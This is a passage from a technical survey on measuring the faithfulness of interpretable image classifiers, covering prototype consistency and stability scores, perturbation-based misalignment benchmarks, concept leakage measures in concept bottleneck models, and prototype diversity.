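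Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, measured how much of the spatial layout is preserved between a shallow layer and a deep one. Within each layer, they computed how similar each position was to every other, then compared the two patterns. In ResNet34, a common image backbone, the match was 12.4%. It rose to 70.8% when they added a training penalty for mismatch. The percentages come from an exponential scale, so they can't be read as the share of positions that match. Some mismatch is harmless, since a deep layer should treat two differently lit wings as alike. Still, the size of the increase suggests that ordinary training does little to preserve the layout.

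The enlargement step is still in use. *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026), a prototype model trained with fixed prototype directions, finds the cell with the highest value for each prototype and rescales its coordinates to the photograph. The paper calls the resulting patch "the exact evidence" for the prototype's contribution. This is true of the cell, but whether it is true of the pixels depends on the backbone and can only be determined by testing.

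### Early warnings

Hoffmann and colleagues raised the problem in 2021, in *This Looks Like That... Does It?* As Sacha and colleagues summarise it, the paper found a gap between similarity in the embedding space and similarity in the image, and showed that changes such as JPEG compression can disturb the prototypes. According to Huang and colleagues, it also found that a slight perturbation can move a prototype to a very different part of the object. Compression matters because people hardly notice it. If the photographs of one species came from a website that compressed them heavily, a prototype could encode the compression even though its picture showed a wing.

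In *Sanity Checks for Patch Visualisation in Prototype-Based Image Classification* (2023), Xu-Darme and colleagues argued that the visualisation methods built into ProtoPNet and ProtoTree (a version that arranges prototypes in a decision tree) fail to pick out the image regions the models use, and that other relevance methods do better.

In response, some researchers replaced the enlargement with methods that trace the similarity score back through the network. Others changed the training so that cells and pixels correspond more closely. A third group developed scores to measure how often the pictures mislead.

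### Does the prototype land on the same part?

Huang and colleagues test the meaning claim with a dataset of 200 bird species, CUB-200-2011, in which people have marked the positions of 15 body parts. For each prototype and photograph, they enlarge the similarity map, find its highest point and centre a box of 72 by 72 pixels on it. The box has a fixed size, unlike the one users see. They then list the marked parts inside it. Let oⱼ(x) be a list of 15 zeros and ones for prototype j and photograph x, with a one for each part in the box. Averaging over the set I of test photographs from the prototype's own class gives

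aⱼ = (1/|I|) Σ oⱼ(x).

Each entry of aⱼ is the share of photographs in which the box contains a particular part. A prototype counts as consistent if its largest entry is at least 0.8, and the consistency score is the share of consistent prototypes among all M of them:

consistency = (1/M) Σⱼ 1{max(aⱼ) ≥ 0.8},

where 1{…} equals one if the condition holds and zero otherwise.

Suppose a class has ten test photographs. If a prototype's box contains the beak in nine of them, the eye in eight and the throat in six, its largest entry is 0.9 and the prototype is consistent. If the box contains only the wing in four photographs, only the belly in three and only the feet in the other three, the largest entry is 0.4 and the prototype is not consistent.

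The stability score repeats the procedure after adding random noise ξ with a standard deviation of 0.2:

stability = (1/M) Σⱼ (1/|I|) Σₓ 1{oⱼ(x) = oⱼ(x + ξ)}.

The two lists must match exactly. A box that contains the beak and eye before the noise, and the beak, eye and throat afterwards, counts as a failure even if it moved only a few pixels. Huang and colleagues also ran a version with noise designed to disturb the similarity map, and report that it agreed with the random version. (Stability as a general requirement for explanations is the subject of a later section.)

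They tested ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and three other existing models. ProtoPool shares prototypes between classes, Deformable ProtoPNet has prototypes whose pieces can shift relative to each other, and TesNet gives each class its own region of the embedding space. The values below are percentages for the ResNet34 backbone.

| Model | Consistency | Stability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 10.0 | 21.6 | 70.1 |
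| ProtoPNet | 15.1 | 53.8 | 79.2 |
| ProtoPool | 32.4 | 57.6 | 80.3 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 39.9 | 57.0 | 81.1 |
| TesNet | 53.3 | 65.4 | 82.8 |
| Huang and colleagues' full model | 70.6 | 72.1 | 84.0 |

ProtoPNet's consistency ranged from 15.1% to 31.6% across five backbones, so by this standard more than two thirds of its prototypes don't stand for a fixed body part. This is a serious problem for a model whose published explanations show one prototype for the head and another for the wing. Even at 15%, a model with 2,000 prototypes would have about 300 consistent ones from which a paper could choose its pictures.

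Models with higher accuracy generally scored higher on both consistency and stability, and Huang and colleagues conclude that interpretability and accuracy need not conflict. But accuracy can't replace these scores. Carretero and colleagues removed two components of OPAL that make prototypes compete for positions and tie each prototype to a single cell. Accuracy fell only from 85.6% to 85.0%, while consistency fell from 50.5% to 40.3% and stability from 75.9% to 65.1%.

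### Two ways to fool the scores

The consistency score depends heavily on the size of the box. If the box covered the whole photograph, every prototype's list would contain every visible part. All of a class's prototypes would then count as consistent if any one part was visible in at least 80% of the class's photographs. Stability would be 100%, because noise doesn't move the marked parts, and neither score would depend on what the prototypes detect.

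The 72-pixel box is much smaller, covering about 10% of a 224-by-224 photograph, but it has a milder version of the same problem. The eye, beak and throat are close together, and on a small bird one box may contain most of the body. A prototype that matches different parts of the head in different photographs can therefore count as consistent. The scores need to be compared with how often a box placed at a random point on the bird would pass, a baseline similar to the random subgraphs in the graph experiments.

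The threshold can also reject good prototypes. If a bird's legs are hidden in 30% of the photographs, a perfect leg detector gets an entry of only 0.7 for legs, and it fails unless its box includes some other part often enough. With 30 test photographs, a prototype must hit the same part in 24 of them to count as consistent, so one that hits it in 23 adds nothing to the score. Reporting the distribution of the prototypes' largest entries would avoid this sharp cutoff.

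Even a well-chosen box can cover the same part every time while the prototype responds to something else. Suppose a species almost always appears on water, and a prototype responds to the bright edge where the water meets the bird's dark head. Its box contains the eye and beak in every photograph, so its largest entry is 1.0. If we repainted the water and left the head alone, the activation would drop sharply, but computing the consistency score involves no such change. The shifted grid can also make the score misleading. If most photographs of a species show the bird facing left, a head detector whose box is always one cell too far to the right will cover the back in those photographs and be scored as a consistent back detector.

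Both scores compare a box with human marks, so they test whether the prototype's position is predictable in human terms, but not which property at that position matters. A prototype that always lands on a red head might respond to its colour, shape or texture, and the user has to guess which.

### The need for marked parts

Calculating these scores requires images with annotated parts. Carretero and colleagues tested OPAL on five datasets of birds, cars, pets, dogs and flowers, but could report consistency and stability only for the birds, because the other four datasets have no part annotations. OPAL scored 50.5% on consistency and 75.9% on stability, ranking second on both among the seven models compared. LucidPPN had the highest consistency, at 71.2%, and PIP-Net had the highest stability, at 89.7%.

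These numbers don't support a precise ranking of the models. The values for ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and ProtoPool come from the earlier experiments with the ResNet152 backbone, while OPAL's main results use ConvNeXt-Tiny. ProtoPNet's consistency almost doubles between ResNet34 (15.1%) and ResNet152 (28.3%), so changing the backbone alone can shift a score by more than many of the gaps between models. Carretero and colleagues also suggest that LucidPPN scores well partly because its training uses part masks from another model, which gives it an advantage on a test of object parts.

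The comparison also depends on the choice of competitor. Tan and colleagues report 62.3% consistency and 79.5% stability for their method on ResNet34, compared with 52.9% and 66.3% for the base version of Huang and colleagues' model. The full version of that model reaches 70.6% and 72.1%, so it is more consistent than Tan and colleagues' method but less stable. Their method still scores well using prototypes from an ordinary network that wasn't trained to be interpretable, so a high score evidently doesn't require a self-explainable design.

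Purity is another measure based on marked parts. For each prototype, evaluators find the ten image patches that match it best and calculate the largest share that contain the same part. If eight of the ten show a wing, purity is 0.8. Because purity uses only the best matches, it can be high even when the prototype matches different parts in the remaining photographs. The consistency score uses every test photograph of the class.

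Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues (2026) report in *ProtoQuant* that the original PIP-Net has a purity of 0.93 on test images, compared with 0.46 for ProtoPNet, 0.36 for ProtoPool and 0.14 for ProtoTree. PIP-Net normally uses a 28-by-28 feature map. When they gave it the standard 7-by-7 map and froze most of its backbone, purity fell to 0.34. A finer grid makes each patch smaller and its position more precise, which could account for much of the original score. But the experiment changed both the grid and the training, so it can't show how much each contributed.

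### Do pixels outside the box matter?

Sacha and colleagues test the location claim directly, without using marked parts. If the box contains everything the prototype responds to, changing the image outside the box should not affect that response.

Their benchmark first finds the prototype with the highest activation on a photograph and draws its box using the top-10% rule. It then alters only the pixels outside the box, using projected gradient descent, a method that repeatedly nudges pixels in whichever direction most reduces a chosen score. Here the score is the prototype's activation. The attack takes 40 steps of at most 0.01 each, with a total limit of 0.4. Four measures compare the photograph before and after:

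- **Location change** is one minus the overlap of the old and new boxes, where overlap means the area they share divided by the area they cover together.
- **Activation change** is the fall in the prototype's activation as a share of its original value.
- **Rank change** is the increase in the number of prototypes from other classes that have a higher activation than this one.
- **Accuracy change** is the fall in the model's accuracy, in percentage points.

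All four are ideally zero. Suppose a 72-by-72 box moves 36 pixels sideways. The old and new boxes share 2,592 pixels and together cover 7,776, so the overlap is one third and the location change is about 67%. If the activation falls from 4 to 3, the activation change is 25%.

ProtoPNet's mean location change of 24.0% doesn't show what happened in individual photographs. Every box of that size could have shifted sideways by about ten pixels, which few users would notice, or about a quarter of the boxes could have moved to a completely different place.

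The results for four models with a ResNet34 backbone, averaged over three training runs, were as follows.

| Model | Location change | Activation change | Rank change | Accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0% | 23.7% | 13.5 | 8.2 |
| TesNet | 16.0% | 3.4% | 2.9 | 5.8 |
| ProtoPool | 31.8% | 11.2% | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| ProtoTree | 27.7% | 6.5% | 12.7 | 12.1 |

Changing pixels that ProtoPNet's picture shows as irrelevant lowers its strongest activation by almost a quarter. This is probably partly due to the size of the receptive field. With VGG16, a backbone with smaller receptive fields, ProtoPNet's activation change fell to 7.0% and its location change to 17.9%.

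Because this kind of attack is designed to find the worst case, it proves that pixels outside the box can affect the score, but not that they affect it much in ordinary photographs. A low value is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a better attack might have succeeded. Like the consistency score, the benchmark is less reliable when a model's similarity maps produce very large boxes, which here leave the attacker few pixels to alter. Papers should therefore report the average box size alongside the four measures.

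### What each misalignment measure tests

Location change and activation change test the location claim. The other two measures are harder to interpret. A bird's wings and tail lie outside the box on its head, and other prototypes may use and correctly display them. The attack can damage those parts too, so a fall in accuracy doesn't prove that any box was misleading. A cleaner version of the attack would alter only pixels outside the boxes of every prototype that contributes to the prediction.

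Rank change also depends on how many prototypes a model has. ProtoPool shares prototypes between classes and needs fewer, so fewer could come to rank above the original prototype.

The same shift in an embedding can change the activation by different amounts, depending on the similarity formula. Suppose the attack increases the distance d between an embedding and the prototype from 0.1 to 0.2. With ProtoPNet's logarithmic formula, the activation falls from about 4.6 to 3.3, or 29%. If a model instead used the inner product of vectors of length one, which equals 1 − d²/2, the activation would fall from 0.995 to 0.980, or 1.5%.

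This may explain some of TesNet's advantage, since TesNet compares embeddings with prototypes by projection, which is closely related to the inner product. Sacha and colleagues removed the special terms from TesNet's training objective and found that its activation change stayed low, at 1.6% with both removed. They also attribute TesNet's robustness to its similarity function, but they treat that robustness as a real improvement in the explanations. TesNet's good rank change partly supports this view, because a ranking doesn't depend on the scale of the scores.

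Training can reduce misalignment considerably. Sacha and colleagues passed each image through the network twice, once in full and once with everything outside the highlighted region blanked out, and penalised differences between the two similarity maps. They also covered random rectangles in the training images. Together these changes cut ProtoPNet's location change from 24.0% to 8.5% and its activation change from 23.7% to 1.7%, with no loss of accuracy on unaltered images. The paired passes made training about 40% slower. ProtoPool hardly benefited, with a location change of 30.0% after training. Because the training closely resembles the test, it would be useful to test the models with a different kind of alteration outside the highlighted region.

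### Recent values

*ProtoQuant* keeps a pretrained backbone frozen and compares each cell with a learned list of typical embeddings. Janusz and colleagues ran the misalignment benchmark on two versions, one with a convolutional backbone and one with a vision transformer, a network in which every patch of the image can use information from every other patch. They compared ProtoQuant with two recent models, ProtoViT and InfoDisent.

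| Model | Location change | Activation change | Rank change | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoQuant, convolutional | 11.72% | 6.80% | 0.34 | 87.92%, 86.19% |
| ProtoQuant, transformer | 20.30% | 0.07% | 0.23 | 85.21%, 84.86% |
| ProtoViT, transformer | 21.68% | 2.92% | 1.28 | 85.40%, 82.80% |
| InfoDisent, transformer | 0.37% | 0.11% | 13.66 | 83.66%, 67.21% |

InfoDisent has nearly perfect results for location and activation, yet its accuracy falls by 16.45 points. Its leading prototype barely weakens, so prototypes from other classes must have become strong enough to overtake it. A user would see the same box with the same score, and often a different prediction. This is the clearest sign in these results that an explanation can be incomplete even when its box is correctly placed.

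In the transformer version of ProtoQuant, by contrast, activation and accuracy hardly change, but the boxes move almost as much as ProtoViT's. Janusz and colleagues attribute the movement to inaccurate methods of drawing prototypes. They may be right, but users see the drawing, so the explanation is still faulty for them.

The tiny activation change may partly reflect ProtoQuant's formula, which converts the similarities at each position into shares that sum to one. If two candidates score 10 and 0, the first gets a share of 0.99995. If its score drops to 8, its share falls by only 0.03%, to 0.99966. The convolutional version uses the same conversion, but its activation still falls by 6.80%, so the backbone must matter as well.

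### Do the two groups of scores rank models alike?

Four models appear in both sets of ResNet34 results. Consistency and stability both rank them, from best to worst, as TesNet, ProtoPool, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. TesNet also comes first on every misalignment measure except accuracy change, where ProtoPool beats it by one point. The other three models rank differently on the misalignment measures. ProtoPool is second on consistency but last on location change, while ProtoTree is last on consistency but second on activation change.

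Rank correlation measures how closely two orders agree, with 1 for identical orders and 0 for no relationship. The correlation with the consistency order is 0.4 for location change and activation change, and 0.8 for rank change and accuracy change. Even 0.8 is weak evidence with four models, since a random order would score at least that high one time in six.

Some disagreement between the measures is reasonable because they test different claims. For example, ProtoPool's prototypes may land on the same body part fairly often while drawing on pixels well outside the box. But purity and consistency both test the meaning claim, and ProtoPool still scores higher than ProtoPNet on consistency and lower on purity.

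The models may also differ between papers. Huang and colleagues report 70.1% accuracy for ProtoTree on ResNet34, whereas Sacha and colleagues report 82.5% with a backbone of the same name. Two networks that far apart in accuracy could easily have different prototypes. Running every metric on the same trained models would separate disagreements between the metrics from differences in training.

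## Named concepts: does each concept carry only its stated meaning?

Each unit in a concept bottleneck model is named after a concept, but its value can also carry information that the name doesn't cover. The names therefore may not remove all the guesswork that image prototypes leave to users.

### From image to concepts to class

In many current models, a pretrained backbone turns the image into an embedding z, a concept layer turns z into scores g(z), and a final layer multiplies those scores by a table of weights W to get a total for each class. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, calculate the contribution of concept i to class j as

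contribution(i, j) = gᵢ(z) × Wⱼᵢ,

which is the concept's activation times its weight. Suppose a photograph scores 2.0 for "red wing" and −1.0 for "webbed feet", and one species gives these concepts weights of 1.5 and −0.8. The contributions are 3.0 and 0.8. The second is positive because the model takes the absence of webbed feet as evidence for the species.

The contributions plus a constant for each class add up to the class total, so they describe the final layer accurately. Whether "red wing: 3.0" is a good explanation depends on what else went into the score of 2.0.

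### How a score leaks

Suppose two equally common species both have red wings. The "red wing" score is 0.71 for every photograph of the first species and 0.74 for every photograph of the second. A final layer can compute 200 × (score − 0.725), which gives −3 for the first species and +3 for the second. After the usual conversion to probabilities, the model assigns the second species a probability of about 5% for photographs of the first species and 95% for photographs of the second. The model displays "red wing" as the reason, although both species have red wings.

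Concept leakage occurs when a concept score carries information about the class beyond the concept's stated meaning. A "red wings" score should separate two species if only one of them has red wings. If both do, a score that still separates them is carrying other information about the class.

Concept accuracy can't show whether a concept carries only its stated meaning. It usually counts any score above 0.5 as "yes", so when the concept is present, scores of 0.71 and 0.74 are both correct, even if the difference between them encodes something else. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls a representation sufficient if it keeps all the information about the concept, and minimal if it keeps nothing else. Concept accuracy is evidence that a representation is sufficient, but not that it is minimal.

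Replacing soft scores, such as 0.71, with hard yes/no scores would remove this code. Hard scores can still leak information through mistakes, for instance if the model reports webbed feet for one species and not for the other when neither has them. But these mistakes lower concept accuracy, so the leak is easier to notice.

The training method also affects whether concepts carry extra information. Koh and colleagues compared three methods. In independent training, the final layer learns from the true concept labels, so it is never trained on the decimals in the predicted scores. In sequential training, the concept layer learns first, and the final layer then learns from its predicted scores, including any accidental patterns in them. Joint training optimises both layers together, with a setting λ that controls how much concept errors count relative to class errors. Only this method rewards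 the concept layer for passing on extra information, much as joint training rewarded the text selectors that encoded labels in punctuation.

### The early studies

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested this on the knee x-rays in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*. They trained models with only one of the ten clinical concepts, which should make it hard to predict the severity grade. The table shows the prediction error (lower is better) for the tenth concept alone and for all ten together.

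| Source of the concept values | Concept 10 only | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Sequential training | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Independent training | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept labels | 0.80 | 0.16 |

The joint model does almost as well with one concept as with ten, and far better than is possible from that concept's true value alone. Its score for that concept must therefore contain information about severity that doesn't belong to the concept. The same happened with each of the other nine concepts. The size of the effect depends on λ, but Margeloiu and colleagues used the same value as Koh and colleagues, so the effect isn't due to an unusual setting.

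They also produced relevance maps for the bird model's concepts. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the map for "leg color" missed the leg. This evidence is weaker, because they suspect that existing relevance methods may not suit concept models. Still, the bird data make it likely that the model predicts concepts from parts of the image other than the ones they name. Every training photograph of a species has the same concept labels, so a network could recognise the species from any feature and then report that species' usual attributes, including the colour of a leg hidden in the grass.

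*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports that Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues then found leakage in sequential training. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), they used the concepts "4" and "5" to predict whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, in a dataset with no 4s or 5s. The true concept labels are always "no" in that dataset, so they can't help with the prediction. Soft scores can help because, for example, a 9 might look slightly more like a 4 than a 0 does.

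Mahinpei and colleagues also warned that hard scores may not prevent leakage. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) say in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* that hard models have no leakage by definition. The disagreement is partly about terms, because Parisini and colleagues reserve "hard" for models that are also trained independently. The final layer of such a model can't have learned to use extra information in the concept layer's mistakes, even if those mistakes contain some.

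### Correcting a concept

A radiologist who overwrites a mistaken bone-spur score is making an intervention. Evaluators can use interventions as a test by replacing predicted scores with the true labels and checking whether the class predictions improve. In the two-species example, the true label for "red wing" is 1, so the final layer computes 200 × (1 − 0.725) = 55 and assigns every bird to the second species, which makes half of the predictions wrong even though the label is correct.

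Parisini and colleagues turn this into a score:

S = A_ref − A_int.

A_int is the model's accuracy after someone corrects every concept, and A_ref is the accuracy of a similar final layer trained on the true labels. Subtracting from A_ref avoids counting errors as leakage when they come from an incomplete vocabulary or a final layer that is too simple. The comparison used pairs of models with nearly identical accuracy on synthetic data. "Logit" means that the concept scores are unbounded numbers rather than probabilities.

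| Dataset and model | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy, probabilities | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0.000 |
| TabularToy, logits | 99.5% | 99.1% | 0.301 |
| 3dshapes, probabilities, λ = 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 0.000 |
| 3dshapes, probabilities, λ = 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 0.674 |

In the last row, correcting every concept lowers class accuracy from 100% to about 33%. Ordinary accuracy figures give no hint of this.

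Parisini and colleagues consider a bad result conclusive evidence of leakage. That seems slightly too strong, because a final layer trained on scores between 0.3 and 0.8 might also respond badly to an unfamiliar 0 or 1. They accept that a good result doesn't rule leakage out. A correction overwrites the leaky score, so the test shows how the final layer handles corrected values, not what information it used before the correction.

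Concept embedding models make the test even less reliable. For each concept, these models compute two vectors from the image, one for "present" and one for "absent", and mix them according to the concept's predicted probability. An intervention selects one of the vectors, but both can contain information about the species. Training also includes simulated interventions. Parisini and colleagues found that on two of five datasets, including the bird dataset, the vectors matching the true concept labels carried more information about the class than the others. A correction can therefore improve accuracy by switching to a more informative vector, even if the concept's meaning contributes little. When researchers removed up to 90% of the bird concepts from such models, accuracy stayed about the same.

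### Measuring the extra information

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proposed two impurity scores in 2023. For the oracle impurity score, evaluators train a small network for each pair of concepts to predict the true label of concept j from the learned score of concept i. They record its performance as an AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. If π is the table of these values for the learned scores and π* is the table for the true labels, then with k concepts

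OIS = (2/k) × ‖π − π*‖,

where ‖…‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Suppose the true labels of "red wing" and "long beak" are unrelated (AUC 0.5) but each learned score predicts the other concept with an AUC of 0.8. The score is √(0.3² + 0.3²), or about 0.42. The niche impurity score extends the idea to groups, by testing whether several scores together reveal a concept outside the group.

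The oracle score measures what concepts reveal about each other, so it can miss direct leakage about the class. Parisini and colleagues also found that it was well above zero for hard models and changed considerably when they recalculated it for the same model. They propose two scores based on mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Let ĉᵢ be the learned score for concept i, cᵢ its true label, y the class and H(y) the uncertainty about the class. The concepts-task leakage score is

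CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y)).

With two equally common species, H(y) is one bit. Both species have red wings, so the true label provides zero bits about the class, while 0.71 or 0.74 provides the full bit. CTL is therefore 1. If we round both scores to "yes", it falls to 0. The interconcept leakage score, ICL, makes the same kind of comparison between pairs of concepts:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ))).

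Both are averaged over the vocabulary. Across eight experimental settings, CTL's correlation with the intervention score ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 and was always higher than the oracle impurity score's. Parisini and colleagues claim the same advantage for ICL, but in their figures the oracle score correlated slightly better than ICL in three settings. The comparison also uses interventions as the reference, and interventions miss some leakage.

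These scores helped identify causes of leakage. Removing concepts that the task needs increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, and using a linear final layer for a nonlinear task increased it in seven of nine. Designers often choose a linear final layer because people can read its weights, but this can make the concept scores less trustworthy.

CTL and ICL measure concepts one or two at a time, so they can miss information about the task that scores carry only in combination. Suppose the last digits of two scores each look random, but they match for one species and differ for the other. Neither score alone predicts the species or the other score, so CTL and ICL are both zero, yet the two scores together identify the species every time. A linear final layer couldn't use this information, but a deeper network in its place could.

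Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, use all the scores at once:

leakage = I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

Leakage is the amount by which the learned scores reduce uncertainty about the class when the true concepts are already known. Evaluators estimate it by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on both the concepts and the scores, then subtracting the second classifier's remaining uncertainty from the first's. If 1.0 bit remains for the first and 0.2 bits for the second, the estimated leakage is 0.8 bits. In synthetic data with a controlled amount of leakage, the estimates generally followed the true trend. However, they varied with the choice of classifier, and some were negative on small datasets, although true leakage cannot be negative.

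Debole, Barbiero and colleagues take a simpler approach in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025). They train linear classifiers on growing sets of concepts, once with predicted scores and once with true labels, and average how much better the classifiers do with the predicted scores.

A model can have a low leakage score without using its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a CTL of 0.0523 for an ordinary concept bottleneck and 0.0017 for ECBM, which predicts the class from the image instead of from the concepts. ECBM's concepts leak little because the class prediction doesn't depend on them. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) addresses this problem for models whose final layer receives extra image information alongside the concepts, by counting that information as a source of leakage.

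### Meaningless concepts

All of these leakage measures need true concept labels. Many recent models have none, because a language model generates the vocabulary and a vision-language model, such as CLIP, scores how well each phrase matches the image. A cruder test that also works for these models is to replace the vocabulary with nonsense and retrain.

High accuracy is not evidence that a model's concepts mean anything. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) used random strings such as "hboxpfschan" and terms from Roman law as concepts in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, which introduces the CBM-Suite framework. Models with a linear concept layer still exceeded 85% accuracy on ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes.

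This happens because if the concept layer multiplies the embedding by one matrix and the final layer multiplies the result by another, the two steps are equivalent to a single multiplication. For example, with an embedding (z₁, z₂), two nonsense concepts could have the scores z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂. Half their sum is z₁ and half their difference is z₂, so the final layer can recover the whole embedding and classify the image as if the concepts weren't there.

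Srivastava and colleagues proved a general version. For an embedding of length d and k random concepts, the expected squared error in imitating a linear classifier with weights w is at most

λmax × (1 − k/d) × ‖w‖² when k < d, and zero when k ≥ d,

where λmax is the largest variance of the embeddings in any direction. Tapli and colleagues say that linear models behave independently of their concept set, but the theorem suggests a qualification. With few concepts, some of the embedding is lost, and the choice of concepts can matter.

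### Limiting the number of concepts

Srivastava and colleagues therefore want to compare models that use equally few concepts. Their number of effective concepts, NEC, is the average number of non-zero weights per class in the final layer:

NEC = (1/C) Σⱼ Σᵢ 1{Wⱼᵢ ≠ 0},

where C is the number of classes. If one species uses three concepts and another uses seven, NEC is 5. The table shows accuracy at NEC = 5 for a random concept layer, for LF-CBM (an earlier model with a machine-written vocabulary) and for VLG-CBM, which uses an object detector to check which concepts appear in each training image.

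| Concept layer | Birds, CLIP backbone | Birds, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25.37% | 68.91% | 41.49% |
| LF-CBM | 31.35% | 53.51% | 60.30% |
| VLG-CBM | 60.38% | 75.79% | 73.15% |

Srivastava and colleagues conclude that a low NEC controls leakage. The first and third columns give some support, but in the second, random concepts beat LF-CBM by 15 points and come within seven points of VLG-CBM. One reason may be that each species can use a different set of five units, and the random layer's 512 units allow about 290 billion such sets.

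A low NEC also doesn't guarantee that any single concept is free of leakage. Our leaky "red wing" score identifies the species with one concept, and single scores were also enough for prediction in Margeloiu and colleagues' knee experiment, where the joint model leaked heavily. NEC is better understood as a limit on how much a user must read.

Showing the top five concepts of a model that uses hundreds can be misleading. When Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights for each bird species, 49% of LF-CBM's predictions changed, as did 81% of those from LaBo, another model with a machine-written vocabulary. Only 0.12% of VLG-CBM's predictions changed, as expected of a model already limited to about five.

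### Changing the concept layer

Tapli and colleagues instead insert a non-linear step into the concept layer, so the two multiplications no longer merge into one. With this change, using nonsense concepts lowers accuracy on ImageNet100 by about 25 percentage points. Tapli and colleagues say the non-linear step forces predictions to pass through the concepts, but the nonsense model must still be roughly 60% accurate, compared with 1% for guessing. The vision-language model's scores for thousands of random strings still contain detailed information about the image, even if nobody can say what any one score means.

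The non-linear step also lowers accuracy with sensible concepts, from 87.96% to 82.27%. Training the final layer to imitate an ordinary classifier recovers about three percentage points. Tapli and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has checked whether this teaches the final layer to exploit leaked information.

They also offer a way to screen a vocabulary before training. For each image, they convert the 100 highest concept scores into shares that sum to one and calculate the entropy, which is low when a few concepts dominate and reaches its maximum of 4.605 when all shares are equal. With the vision-language model SAIL, the relevant ImageNet100 concepts scored 3.660, Roman law terms 4.504 and random strings 4.565. They report a clear separation across models, but with CLIP the Roman law terms had lower entropy than the real bird attributes (4.422 against 4.456), so whether a vocabulary passes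 could depend on the model used to score it.

### Different vocabularies

Comparing two concept models is harder than testing one because their concepts may differ. Koh and colleagues' bird model uses attributes labelled by people, while another model may use phrases from a language model. If one outputs "red wing" and the other "bright plumage", there are no shared labels for measuring concept accuracy, impurity or leakage. NEC and nonsense vocabularies don't need labels, but they don't check what the real concepts mean. *CBX-Bench* (Karadag, Oklan and colleagues, 2026) instead compares judgements of whole explanations for the same image.

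Matching similar phrases wouldn't fully solve this, because "bright plumage" also describes yellow birds. Parisini and colleagues suggest taking models that normally use machine-written vocabularies and testing them on datasets with human concept labels, requiring them to use those concepts instead. Researchers could then score all the models against the same labels, but they would learn little about the vocabularies that users actually see.

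## Diversity, coverage and unused prototypes

A set of prototypes can be poor even if each prototype is accurate, since ten accurate pictures of the same wing explain little more than one. Researchers usually ask for "diverse" prototypes, using the word to cover three properties: the prototypes differ from one another, together they cover the variety in the data, and each one represents some of the data.

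Suppose the class A training inputs in the toy model form two clusters, around (0, 0) and (0, 1). Prototypes at (0, 0) and (0, −50) are very different, but the second has no inputs near it and the upper cluster has no prototype. Prototypes at (0, 0) and (0, 0.1) can each be the closest prototype to some inputs, but they are nearly the same and neither represents the upper cluster well. Prototypes at (0, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1.01) cover both clusters, but a reader gains nothing from the third.

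These failures barely affect accuracy. When Gautam and colleagues removed the part of ProtoVAE's training objective that keeps a class's prototypes apart, the prototypes collapsed to the centre of the class, but accuracy on MNIST fell only from 99.4% to 99.2%.

Duplicate prototypes also occur in models built as their designers intended. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) compared all 9,000 same-class pairs of prototypes in a ProtoPNet trained on birds. It found 63 identical pairs and counted 93 pairs, involving 164 of the 2,000 prototypes, as visually similar. ProtoPNet moves each prototype onto the nearest training patch, so two prototypes can easily end up on the same one. Gautam and colleagues report a worse case in the ProtoVAE paper. In a ProtoPNet trained on sketches, one uninformative sketch represented five of the ten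 "lion" prototypes, and a second sketch represented the other five.

### The KMEx experiments

Gautam and colleagues replaced such examples with scores in their paper on KMEx, which obtains prototypes by clustering a trained network's embeddings. They compared KMEx with ProtoPNet, FLINT and ProtoVAE on seven image datasets: MNIST, FashionMNIST (clothing), SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR-10 and STL-10 (photographs of animals and vehicles), ten classes of QuickDraw sketches, and CelebA (portraits of celebrities, labelled male or female). Each model had 5 prototypes per class (50 in total), except on CelebA, where it had 20 per class (40 in total). They averaged ProtoPNet's grid of embeddings into one so that it would learn whole-image prototypes.

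According to the appendix, ProtoVAE kept its own smaller encoders on MNIST, FashionMNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 because it failed to converge on some datasets with the ResNet34 encoder used for the other models. On those four datasets, a difference between ProtoVAE and another model could therefore come from the encoder. The main text lists ResNet34 as the encoder for every model.

### Counting unused prototypes

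An unused prototype is never the closest one to any training example. Gautam and colleagues call this ghosting. With K classes and L prototypes per class, their score is

unused share = 1 − (1/KL) Σₖ Σₗ 1{pₖₗ is the most similar prototype to at least one training input},

where pₖₗ is prototype l of class k. If no training input in the toy model falls in the quarter of the plane nearest to B2, the unused share is 1 − 3/4 = 0.25. The averages over five training runs were as follows.

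| Model | MNIST | FashionMNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | QuickDraw | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 0.610 | 0.580 | 0.490 | 0.165 | 0.221 | 0.156 | 0.695 |
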